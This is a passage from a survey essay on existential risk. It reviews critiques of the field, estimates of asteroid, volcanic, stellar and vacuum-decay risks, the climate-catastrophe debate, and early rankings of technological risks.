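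They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions, borrow better methods from climate science and disaster research, and bring in people with different backgrounds and beliefs. Most importantly, they want deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge the field's policy recommendations. In his book, Kemp imagines such a jury in 1945, deciding whether to test the first atomic bomb after physicists had raised the possibility of it igniting the atmosphere. He told Wismayer that 100 randomly chosen Americans would almost certainly have said no. He may be right, but a jury in wartime might have approved the test.

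Their evidence for democracy varies in quality. They cite research by Hong and Page in which diverse groups of problem-solvers outperformed less diverse groups whose members were individually better. That result comes from mathematics and computer models, and a real assembly may not satisfy their assumptions. The historical evidence is more persuasive. Democracies prevent famines, and surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons, which fits voters' interest in avoiding disasters that would kill them.

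Citizens have less reason to protect people who will live much later, and those people have no vote. Public caution can also be a problem. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that citizens are too nervous about genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. An assembly that rejected a useful vaccine technology for similar reasons would increase the danger. Public consent is still a good safeguard against extreme measures, but it's less clear that it would improve estimates of risk.

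### When the response is the danger

Cremer and Kemp fear that attempts to prevent an existential catastrophe could cause one. They call the tendency of governments to seize emergency powers in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex". Forty-five days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance and detention. During the Cold War, it gave the President alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. One study of natural disasters found more deaths where governments had used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, but it does not support the idea that emergency powers save lives.

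The threat of extinction could justify stronger powers than any other threat. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considers what would happen if someone discovered a technology that destroys civilisation by default, such as a nuclear weapon anyone could make at home. He suggests that survival might then require worldwide surveillance, and describes a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. His proposal applies only if such a technology is possible. Cremer and Kemp reply that aspiring autocrats may ignore this condition, and that the armies, states and companies most likely to build dangerous technology often control the surveillance as well.

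Proponents of this view would rather stop developing dangerous technology. Bostrom thinks that giving up technological development is hardly realistic and would be so harmful that it would itself amount to a catastrophe. Ord warns that permanently giving up further progress would leave humanity to be destroyed by natural risks. He is right in the long run, but natural extinction could be very far off. Cremer and Kemp quote a best guess for its probability of at most 0.05% per century, and at that rate humanity would last around 200,000 years on average. That leaves plenty of time to develop defences against asteroids and volcanoes while banning more dangerous work.

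It is unclear whether bans on technologies would hold. Supporters of bans cite weather warfare, which the United States tried in Vietnam and a 1976 convention seems to have curtailed. But states may find it much harder to give up a technology that promises large profits or a decisive military advantage.

### Torres's charge

Émile Torres, who co-wrote the history of the field's three waves with Beard, goes further. Torres argues that if enough value lies in the future, almost any act that makes that future more likely can seem justified, while present suffering that doesn't threaten it seems unimportant. Cremer and Kemp attribute the same worry to the philosopher Peter Singer.

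If a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth as much as saving a billion people, someone who cared only about the total could justify killing just under a billion people to achieve it. Cremer and Kemp don't think most supporters of the approach want anything like this. They compare them to Marx, who never intended communism to justify dictatorship, though Stalin used his ideas to do so.

Bostrom's defenders can reply that he never proposed such a calculation as a complete guide to action. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, alongside other moral aims, and by 2013 he was warning that people might use speculative risks to excuse violence. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill innocent people can follow maxipok within that limit. This answers the charge that the view requires atrocities, but is less effective against the charge that it makes them tempting, because a moral limit is hardest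 to keep when the stakes on the other side seem astronomical.

Critics often cite Bostrom's 2002 discussion of preemptive strikes, in which he treats a decision to develop a technology that could cause extinction as an act of aggression. The example is less damning than it looks, because many people who never think about the far future would also allow force to stop a device that was about to kill eight billion people. The far future makes a difference when the threat is remote or improbable, since 10¹⁶ future lives can make up for a tiny probability and eight billion usually can't. Torres's charge is strongest in those cases, but it rests on the logic of the texts and on historical analogy, not on anything longtermists have done on that scale.

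Torres also objects to the posthuman goal. Under Bostrom's broad definition of humanity, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp add that pursuing the goal could be dangerous, since genetic enhancement might create a ruling caste and expansion into space might start an arms race. In a 2018 paper on maxipok and space settlement, Torres argued that colonists would split into species and civilisations too far apart for any government to police, each with reason to fear the others. If so, settling space might lead to constant war rather than make humanity safer.

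Transhumanists can answer that they want people to be free to change, and that a species which gradually alters itself by choice hasn't been killed. This distinction is reasonable, provided that people who don't want to change can refuse and still live well. But Bostrom thinks that permanently ruling out such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe. Under maxipok, a worldwide vote to stay human forever could therefore be an outcome to prevent, even if everyone took part and nearly everyone agreed.

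## Risks from space and from volcanoes

Asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and exploding stars would threaten humanity even if it banned every technology that might destroy it. Their frequency is one of the easier things in the field to estimate, because they have happened for hundreds of millions of years and left traces in rocks and fossils.

### Asteroids and comets

The blast from a large asteroid impact would destroy one region, and most deaths elsewhere would come from hunger after dust and sulphur compounds dimmed the sun. Researchers disagree about how large an asteroid would have to be to have these global effects. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) gives the common view that anything wider than a kilometre could cause a global catastrophe, and that such objects hit about once every 700,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's *An upper bound for the background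 rate of human extinction* (2019) cites work suggesting that a one-kilometre impact would not be enough, and that impacts that seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen only about once every 15 million years.

Astronomers have found most of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 and estimates that 50 remain to be found, which would mean about 95% are known. The sizes are a bit uncertain, because astronomers usually infer them from brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) uses infrared data to allow for this and estimates a total of 830, give or take 60, which is fewer than NASA already lists.

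Surveys have lowered the estimated risk from asteroids this large. If they hit every 500,000 years on average, the chance of an impact in any given century is 1 in 5,000. Astronomers know of none on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years, so nearly all the remaining danger comes from the 5% they haven't found. If those are no more likely to hit than the known ones, the chance of an impact in the next century is roughly 1 in 90,000. Posner's figure of 1 in 250,000 per year, for an asteroid two kilometres across, now looks much too high.

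Comets are harder to guard against than asteroids because one arriving from the outer solar system could be large and fast, and might give only months of warning. The European Space Agency (ESA) listed only 125 near-Earth comets in November 2026, compared with 43,112 near-Earth asteroids.

Surveys of smaller asteroids are much less complete. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45%, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find the rest by their heat, which makes dark asteroids easier to detect because they absorb more sunlight. Funding problems delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028, and NASA (2026) was still working on the spacecraft in October. An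 asteroid of this size could devastate a region but not the world, so the gap matters more for ordinary disaster planning than for existential risk.

In 2022 NASA tested asteroid deflection by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and changed its orbit. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that humanity still had no way to deflect the thousands of asteroids it hasn't tracked. An asteroid ten kilometres across would have more than 200,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so the test is only limited evidence that anyone could move one.

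### Volcanoes and exploding stars

A very large eruption dims the sun mainly by releasing sulphur gas, which forms tiny acid droplets that reflect sunlight. Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, and harvests failed in Europe and North America the following summer. A supervolcano throws out many times as much material as Tambora did.

Estimates of how often such eruptions happen have changed a lot. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate of once every 1.1 million years and a 2018 estimate, by Jonathan Rougier and colleagues, of once every 17,000 years. The newer figure implies a chance of about 1 in 170 per century, far higher than for any large impact. It also implies that *Homo sapiens* has probably lived through about a dozen such eruptions, which is fairly good evidence that they don't usually cause extinction.

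The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra, happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out humanity, because genetic evidence suggests that the population was once very small. But people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, some East African climate records contain no sign of a severe volcanic winter, and most species of great ape show no fall in numbers then. A brief disaster is still possible, because records averaged over decades could miss a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery.

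Flood basalt eruptions are far larger and slower than explosive ones, covering vast areas with lava over many thousands of years. The gases they release can change the climate and ocean chemistry. These eruptions occur about every 20 to 30 million years, and geologists have linked several of them to mass extinctions.

A nearby supernova, the explosion of a star, would harm life on Earth by damaging the ozone layer. Its radiation would break up nitrogen in the atmosphere, forming nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone. More of the sun's ultraviolet light would then reach the surface and harm crops and plankton. A gamma-ray burst would have the same effect from much further away, but only if its narrow beam pointed at the Earth. Adrian Melott and colleagues suggested in 2004 that a burst started the mass extinction at the end of the Ordovician period, about 440 million years ago, though this remains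 a hypothesis.

The intervals below are the ones Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected, converted into a chance per century:

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 |
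| Flood basalt | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

These are the chances of the event happening, and the chance that it kills everyone is lower, perhaps much lower. The asteroid rows are long-run averages and don't reflect the survey findings.

### What 200,000 years of survival shows

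A list of hazards gives too low a total if it leaves something out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how high the natural risk of extinction could be, given that humans are still here. Suppose there is a constant probability *m* each year that some natural event kills everyone. The chance of surviving *T* years is then *e*^(−*mT*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years:

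- If *m* is 1 in 14,000, then *mT* is about 14.3, and the chance of surviving this long is less than one in a million.
- If *m* is 1 in 87,000, then *mT* is about 2.3, and the chance is about one in ten.

A natural risk of 1 in 14,000 per year is almost impossible to reconcile with the fossil evidence, while 1 in 87,000 would require only a little luck. Both numbers are upper bounds, and a risk of one in a billion would fit the evidence even better. The second calculation also doesn't mean that the true risk has a 90% chance of being below 1 in 87,000, because that chance depends on how likely someone thought each level of risk was before seeing the evidence.

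A longer record of survival gives a lower ceiling on the extinction rate. Counting from a 315,000-year-old fossil found in Morocco lowers the one-in-ten figure to 1 in 137,000, and counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000. The last figure seems less secure because several human species died out during those two million years, and the survival of the genus is weaker evidence about the safety of any one species in it. For comparison, the highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite from the fossil record of other mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year. That is well below the ceiling of 1 in 137,000 but above the ceiling of 1 in 870,000.

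The newer eruption rate, once in 17,000 years, is the only one in the table that comes close to the loosest ceiling, 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that the rate exceeds this ceiling, but it is slightly below it. The rate does exceed 1 in 87,000, which again suggests that most of these eruptions don't threaten the whole species.

The argument covers all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has thought of, as long as they are no more dangerous now than they were in the Stone Age. It doesn't cover new technologies, because they didn't exist for almost all of those 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Even if they had carried a 1% risk of extinction every year, humanity would have had a 44% chance of surviving this long, so its survival is only weak evidence that the risk is lower than that.

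Some risks are partly natural. Air travel could spread a new disease that would once have died out locally, and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. The upper limit on natural extinction risk is still of some help in judging these risks. Anyone who thinks natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous.

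The survival record also concerns only extinction, so it reveals little about whether an eruption could permanently wreck an industrial civilisation.

### The anthropic shadow

Any species that studies its own past will find that it survived, however dangerous that past was, so human survival might seem to be no evidence of how large the risks were.

Ćirković illustrated this problem with a toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). In 2010 he, Sandberg and Bostrom named the effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that the Earth's record contains too few catastrophes of the kind that would have prevented observers from appearing. Life would have had plenty of time to recover from a huge impact two billion years ago, but the same impact one million years ago might have left no observers today.

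Suppose that half of 1,000 Earth-like planets suffer a giant impact at some late stage, and that scientists evolve on all 500 of the planets that escape but on only 50 of those that are hit. Of the 550 planets with scientists, about 9% have a crater from such an impact. Scientists who took that figure as the chance of an impact would greatly underestimate it, because the true chance is 50%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether a selection effect like this could invalidate their ceilings on the extinction rate. They supposed that a species must pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. If this step can happen at any time, a high extinction rate will tend to leave the species that take it with short records. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years and the step usually takes a million. The few species that take the step will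 do so unusually early, and their records will average about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years would still be very surprising. In this model, the selection effect never raises the ceilings by as much as a factor of two.

The ceilings fail only if the step takes nearly the same time, about 200,000 years, in every species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because the timing varied so much within our own species. Some people in Africa were making advanced tools and art as early as 164,000 years ago, but similar behaviour became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years ago.

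Some recent critics think the idea of an anthropic shadow is mistaken. Leslie's firing squad story illustrates their reasoning. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

The same reasoning applies when the 1,000 planets are compared with a safe universe in which no planet is ever hit. The chance that a given planet has scientists who find no crater is 50% in the dangerous universe and 100% in the safe one. Finding no crater therefore favours the safe universe by two to one, the same result as if selection effects were ignored. The critics argue that believers in the anthropic shadow correct for the missing craters but forget that the existence of scientists is also evidence of safety, and that the two corrections cancel out.

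Defenders can reply that scientists will exist somewhere in either universe, so their existence may not be evidence for either one. If it isn't, finding no crater favours the safe universe by only 1.1 to one, and the shadow effect still applies. Much the same question divides people over the doomsday argument, and it remains unsettled.

This bias matters little for most natural hazards. Astronomers count the asteroids in orbit today and watch stars explode in other galaxies, and the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that these measurements are free of the bias. The bias matters far more for a catastrophe that would leave no trace.

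### Particle accelerators and vacuum decay

In physics, the vacuum is the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. The present vacuum may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If the fields in one spot dropped to a lower-energy state, a bubble of altered physics would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Some people feared that the Brookhaven collider might set this off, or create a black hole or the exotic matter that worried Posner. But cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been causing violent collisions for billions of years without such a disaster. A safety report on the collider suggested that natural collisions would trigger one at least a thousand times as often as the machine would. The Moon has survived even though it has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays.

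This works well for black holes and exotic matter. Tegmark and Bostrom note that if any planet from Mercury to Neptune had turned into either, astronomers would notice from its gravity. But nobody could see vacuum decay coming, since the bubble would arrive almost as soon as its light. Regions of space might be destroyed every 10,000 years on average, and the Earth might have been lucky.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to rule out frequent vacuum decay using the date of the Earth's formation. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is relatively late for a habitable planet. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would have lasted long enough to form planets that late, and almost all observers would live on older ones. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied the number of habitable planets that form at time *t* by *e*^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the average time before a region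 is destroyed. A small *τ* makes a formation date as late as the Earth's very unlikely. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that *τ* is more than 1.1 billion years. If natural disasters of this kind are a thousand times as frequent as accelerator disasters, the risk from accelerators is at most about 10⁻¹² per year.

Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the Earth's formation date generally gives no information about such risks. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet, so young and old planets have the same chance of surviving their next billion years. The extra factor makes sense only for a catastrophe that also prevents planets from forming, such as vacuum decay. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay.

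His other objections are harder to answer. On cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven report shows only that natural disasters are ten times as frequent, which raises the limit to 10⁻¹⁰. He also denies that 10⁻¹² is reassuringly small. Multiplied by the 10¹⁷ future lives he had once calculated, it comes to 100,000 expected deaths per year of operation. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he found that another team's limit for the Brookhaven collider allowed up to 120 expected deaths over ten years, even counting only people then alive. These are upper limits, and the true risk may well be zero, but a laboratory would struggle to get approval for an ordinary hazard with limits this high.

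Physicists disagree about whether vacuum decay is possible. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) approached 105 experts and received 20 replies. The average probability given that the vacuum is metastable was 45.6%, but the answers fell into three groups. Seven experts answered between 70% and 95%, mostly because the standard theory of particle physics predicts metastability. Another seven answered 10% or less, many because they doubt that the theory holds at the high energies involved. The other six answered 50%, often to indicate that nobody knows.

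The experts surveyed also estimated the probability that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven said there was no chance, some of them because the hot early universe would already have triggered it. Five put the probability at 90% or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. The paper reports an average of 18.8%, although the answers it describes imply at least 25%, and almost none of the experts gave an answer close to either figure.

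Stone and colleagues stress that this does not affect the safety of existing or planned accelerators. The experts who thought it possible were thinking of machines as wide as the Sun, or artificial black holes. If they are right, the danger lies in the far future. The colonies that Bostrom expects to protect a mature civilisation would then be no defence, because a bubble that started on one planet would eventually reach every colony within range of its light.

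## Environmental risks

Climate change is already happening, and researchers disagree about how bad it could get. In 2002 Bostrom classified moderate warming and threats to biodiversity as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from them. He put runaway warming last in his list of eleven causes of sudden extinction, ranked roughly by probability.

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) called for research on whether warming could cause worldwide collapse or even extinction. It focused less on runaway warming than on the combined effects of several moderate problems occurring at once. Environmental damage might make the planet uninhabitable, bring down the systems that feed people, or make war and other catastrophes more likely. The first is very unlikely. The other two depend on how societies respond, which climate models don't cover.

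### How much warming to expect

Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C above pre-industrial levels in 2025, according to Anderson's *Planet on Course to Permanently Breach 1.5°C Limit by 2030* (2026). The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in October 2026 that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5 °C. Even the lowest scenario still available peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

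Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP report, puts warming by 2100 at 2.8 °C under current policies and 2.1 °C if governments meet all their pledges. UNEP normally quotes the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, so warming could exceed 2.8 °C. *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (Skeptical Science, 2025) collects central estimates from several groups, which range from 2.4 to 2.9 °C.

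Aris's *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026) reports that modellers have lowered their highest scenario from 4.6 to 3.3 °C of warming by 2100, because the old one assumed that coal use would grow and renewables would stay expensive, neither of which happened. But a team at ETH Zurich found that the climate models that best match recent observations project 25% more warming for the same emissions, according to bne IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more*. That would raise the projection for current policies in Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) from 2.6 to 3.25 °C, and the new highest scenario from 3.3 to about 4.1 °C.

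Warming would continue after 2100 if emissions did. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at today's rate raise peak warming by about 0.1 °C, so another century at that rate would add roughly 2 °C.

### Whether the Earth could become uninhabitable

In a runaway greenhouse, heat evaporates seawater, the vapour traps more heat, and this continues until the oceans are gone. Something like it may have happened on Venus, where the surface is about 450 °C. A very moist atmosphere can radiate only a limited amount of heat to space, and a runaway starts when a planet absorbs more sunlight than that limit, which the Earth does not. In 2012 the planetary scientists Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson concluded that people probably couldn't start a runaway by adding carbon dioxide, even in principle. They were less confident in ruling out that emissions could push the climate into a much hotter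 but stable state, because the physics of clouds in hot, steamy air is poorly understood.

Kemp and colleagues cite two modelling studies of such cloud effects. In one, extra carbon dioxide tipped a simulated planet into a state with average sea-surface temperatures of at least 57 °C. The result is weak evidence about the Earth because the simulated planet was covered entirely in ocean. In the other, the low cloud decks that shade large parts of the subtropical oceans broke up, adding about 8 °C of warming. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the breakup occurred at 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about three times the present level, and that the study's authors stressed the uncertainties.

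People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated that some regions would begin to pass this limit at about 7 °C of global warming. At 11 to 12 °C, places that now hold most of the world's population would pass it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives a best estimate of 3 °C of eventual warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. On that estimate, 1,300 parts per million would cause between 6 and 7 °C, and losing the clouds would take the total to nearly 15 °C.

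This is probably the most serious way emissions could make most of the planet uninhabitable, but it would require far more carbon dioxide than current policies would produce this century. Even then, people might survive near the poles and in mountains. Ord and MacAskill both judge the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low.

### Food, ice and ocean currents

Food supplies could fail at much lower temperatures. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four leading maize regions, where the chance of losing more than a tenth of production in a given year is 7% at 2 °C of warming and 86% at 4 °C. Governments could respond with grain reserves, different crops or less meat, but export bans would worsen shortages in countries that import food.

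They also mapped places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C. Only 0.8% of the Earth's land is that hot today, mostly in the Sahara, and about 30 million people live there. By around 2070, about two billion would live in such places under a scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth. The emissions in that scenario now look too high, but it reaches 2.8 °C of warming in 2070, the same as Rogelj's figure for 2100. Current policies might therefore produce similar heat about 30 years later, though probably with fewer people exposed.

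A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if warming stops. In 2025 the *Global Tipping Points Report* concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point, for which the central estimate is 1.2 °C of warming. Irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet might begin at around 2 °C, according to one modelling study that Kemp and colleagues cite. In the same study, the much larger East Antarctic sheet begins a slow decline at 6 to 9 °C, eventually raising sea levels by more than 40 metres.

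The evidence on the Atlantic current that carries heat to northern Europe is more mixed. Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that the current weakened but never stopped completely in 34 climate models, even under extreme conditions, because winds around Antarctica kept driving it. Later that year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues found that in simulations that ran past 2100, it became extremely weak in all the high-emission runs and some of the lower-emission ones. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a current can become too weak to warm Europe much without stopping.

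Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years* (2026) notes that bringing temperatures back to 1.5 °C would not restore the planet to its earlier state. But irreversible damage to the planet is different from irreversible damage to humanity's potential. If the sea rose 40 metres over many centuries, people would lose most of today's coastal cities but have a long time to build others. A sudden change in rainfall would be more dangerous, because farmers would have only a few seasons to adapt.

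### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

Kemp and colleagues argue that good risk management requires studying the worst plausible cases, and that climate researchers have largely avoided them. They define extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100. Text-mining studies found that IPCC reports cover this range less than its likelihood warrants, and have shifted over time towards 2 °C and below. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 had a dedicated discussion of more extreme effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. Kemp and colleagues suggest several reasons for this neglect, including the Paris Agreement's focus on 1.5 and 2 °C and scientists' fear of sounding alarmist.

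Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, replied that researchers already pay too much attention to extreme futures. The highest emissions scenarios, which they call implausible, made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. Both sides can be right, because a fisheries study that assumes very high emissions adds to Burgess and colleagues' count without showing whether societies would collapse.

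Burgess and colleagues expect a more realistic high-end scenario to cost between 2% and 15% of world output in 2100. Even in a pessimistic economic projection, income per person more than doubles in most countries by then. An income that doubles and then falls by 15% is still 70% higher than it was at the start. The weakness of this argument is that economists infer such losses partly from how economies responded to past weather, which included nothing like a 4 °C rise or several harvests failing at once.

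In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues argued that catastrophe doesn't require very high warming. They listed five layers of risk: emissions, the Earth's response, the resulting impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer independently has a 1% chance of going catastrophically wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

The 99% figure is only an illustration, and the layers are not really five separate ways to fail, since high emissions kill people only through their effects on the climate and on societies. If a catastrophe required all five layers to fail independently, the same numbers would give a chance of one in ten billion. The true structure is somewhere between one failure being enough and all five being required, so the example shows little about the size of the risk.

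Burgess and colleagues also warned that fear of catastrophe can lead to bad policy. Predictions of disastrous overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. Kemp and colleagues answered that research on nuclear winter had instead encouraged disarmament, and that false reassurance is dangerous too. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* (2022), Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga worried that the agenda might make people feel hopeless and that it excluded the communities that would have to act. In *Connecting disciplines and decades* (2022), the disaster researcher Ilan Kelman thought the agenda neglected decades of earlier work on disasters. Kemp and colleagues accepted in *Reply to Kelman* (2022) that there was plenty of earlier work to draw on, but said that little of it considered human extinction.

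The highest scenario has since been lowered, which supports Burgess and colleagues' position on emissions, but the ETH Zurich result is a reason not to dismiss high temperatures. Kemp and colleagues also asked for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. The IPCC chose cities as the subject of the only special report in its current cycle, but its next main assessment will include a chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points.

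### Biodiversity and planetary boundaries

The planetary boundaries framework sets limits for nine processes that keep the Earth in roughly its present condition. These processes include climate change, the health of ecosystems, land and freshwater use, and the flows of nitrogen and phosphorus from fertiliser. *Challenges posed by climate hazards to cardiovascular health and cardiac intensive care*, a medical review, reports, citing a 2023 analysis, that people had crossed six of the nine limits. An update led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in 2025 added ocean acidification as the seventh.

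Researchers set each planetary boundary at the cautious end of the range where they think serious danger might start, so crossing one does not mean that collapse has begun. Their baseline is the stable climate of the past 12,000 years. The boundary for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, which the world passed in the late 1980s. Since then the population has grown by about three billion and people live longer on average. A count of crossed boundaries is therefore a poor measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe. The present carbon dioxide level may still be unsafe, because ice sheets and ecosystems can take centuries to respond.

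The evidence that biodiversity loss alone could be existential is weak. People depend on other species for pollination, fertile soil, fish and clean water, and losing much of this would cause great harm. But ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2018 survey by Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, who found growing scepticism among researchers about an existential threat and argued that civilisation would survive unless something unlikely happened, such as the loss of 90% of biodiversity. Geologists call the loss of 75% of species a mass extinction. A smaller loss could still be very dangerous if it included the few species people eat. Ord thinks environmental damage may also pose threats that nobody has identified yet, which is a good reason for research but doesn't help much in estimating the risk.

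### War and other catastrophes

Climate change might contribute to existential risk mainly by making other disasters more likely. Kemp and colleagues found a large overlap between politically fragile states and the places that will become extremely hot. Their map also shows the capitals of nuclear powers and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. It uses fragility scores from 2021, though a state's stability can change greatly in fifty years. Kemp and colleagues describe the link between climate and conflict as complicated, with the best evidence in places that already have ethnic conflict.

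Climate change could matter even if it raises other existential risks only slightly. Suppose war has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and warming raises that chance to 1.1%. The extra 0.1 percentage points could easily exceed the direct risk from heat. Ord calls something that raises other existential risks in this way an existential risk factor. But recessions and reckless leaders are risk factors too, so the label means little without an estimate of the size of the effect, and nobody has a good estimate for climate change.

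Attempts to cool the planet could add to the danger. Governments might spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would offset the warming without removing the carbon dioxide that causes it. If a war or pandemic then stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise abruptly while people were already struggling to survive. Kemp and colleagues cite research suggesting that spraying could improve the most likely outcome but make the worst one more severe.

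### Whether a collapsed society would recover

If a climate disaster killed billions of people, whether it was endurable or existential would depend largely on whether the survivors' descendants could rebuild. States have repeatedly formed again after collapses, which is encouraging. But those collapses were regional, and the survivors usually had neighbours to trade with and learn from.

The origins of farming are better evidence, because people started farming independently in several regions. All of them started after the last ice age, although *Homo sapiens* had existed for at least 200,000 years. In 2001 Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that ice-age climates had been too dry, too variable and too low in carbon dioxide for agriculture. If they are right, survivors would probably take up farming again wherever the climate was steady enough. Recovery might then be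 easier in a hot but stable world than in a cooler one with shifting rainfall.

It is less clear that survivors could rebuild industry, which has developed independently only once, in Britain, with the help of easily mined coal. Bostrom feared that most easily mined coal might be gone, though he thought surviving records of modern technology could help. Survivors could also salvage metal from ruined cities and make iron with charcoal, as some producers in Brazil still do. But no country has industrialised entirely without fossil fuels.

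Kemp and colleagues use the term latent risk for damage that is manageable in good times but becomes dire after another disaster. Researchers could study this by estimating how much food people could grow at 3 or 4 °C of warming without fertiliser, pumps or modern seed, and how much coal remains within reach of hand tools. Even a very deadly climate disaster would probably not be existential if small groups could usually farm and rebuild. But if rebuilding usually failed, fairly moderate environmental damage could be existential, because it might make the collapse after a nuclear war permanent.

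## Technological risks

Most researchers in the field think new technology accounts for most of the existential risk of the next century. One reason is that humanity's long survival is good evidence that the risk from asteroids and volcanoes is low, but almost no evidence about the risk from new technology.

As Bostrom pointed out in 2002, people are now doing things that had never happened on Earth before. This lack of a record doesn't show that the danger is large, since most inventions have never threatened anyone's survival, but there are more specific reasons for concern. Someone who wants to kill can choose the worst weapon available, whereas an eruption isn't directed at anyone. Viruses and computer programs can copy themselves, so a small release can spread worldwide. And as a technology gets cheaper, safety increasingly depends on its most careless or hostile users.

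### How priorities have changed since 2002

Bostrom offered his ranking of eleven causes of sudden extinction as a starting point for discussion. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply a different order, although they cover every kind of existential catastrophe.

| Danger | Bostrom's rank, 2002 | Ord's view, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | 1 | No separate estimate |
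| Nuclear war | 2 | Far below AI and engineered pandemics |
| The world is a computer simulation and someone shuts it down | 3 | No separate estimate |
| Superintelligence with the wrong goals | 4 | The largest risk |
| Engineered pathogen | 5 | The largest named risk after AI |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 10 | Very small |

Bostrom feared that nanotechnology could produce robots the size of bacteria that build copies of themselves out of dirt or living things. Someone might release them to eat the biosphere, and he thought they would be considerably easier to make than a defence against them. Making them would require no rare isotopes or large factories, so governments would find them harder to control than nuclear weapons. He ranked accidents with them only sixth, because engineers could, for example, make the robots depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature.

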